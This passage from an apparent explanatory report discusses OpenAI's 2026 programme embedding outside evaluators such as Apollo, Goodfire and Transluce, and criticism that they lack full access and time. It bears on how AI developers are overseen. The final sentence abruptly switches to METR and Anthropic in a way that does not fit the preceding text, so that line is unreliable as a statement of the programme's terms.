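- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others make similar criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,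 and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

On 28 November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). His conclusion seems right. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord of September, which calls for independent assessments but may not require as much access as Altman promised.

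At the beginning of December it was still too early to judge the assessments by their findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo plans to stay for four months. Evaluators who have too little time to read all their material can end up in the clerk's position. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

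Under the announced terms, an evaluator such as METR can warn the public that one of Anthropic's models is dangerous, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.
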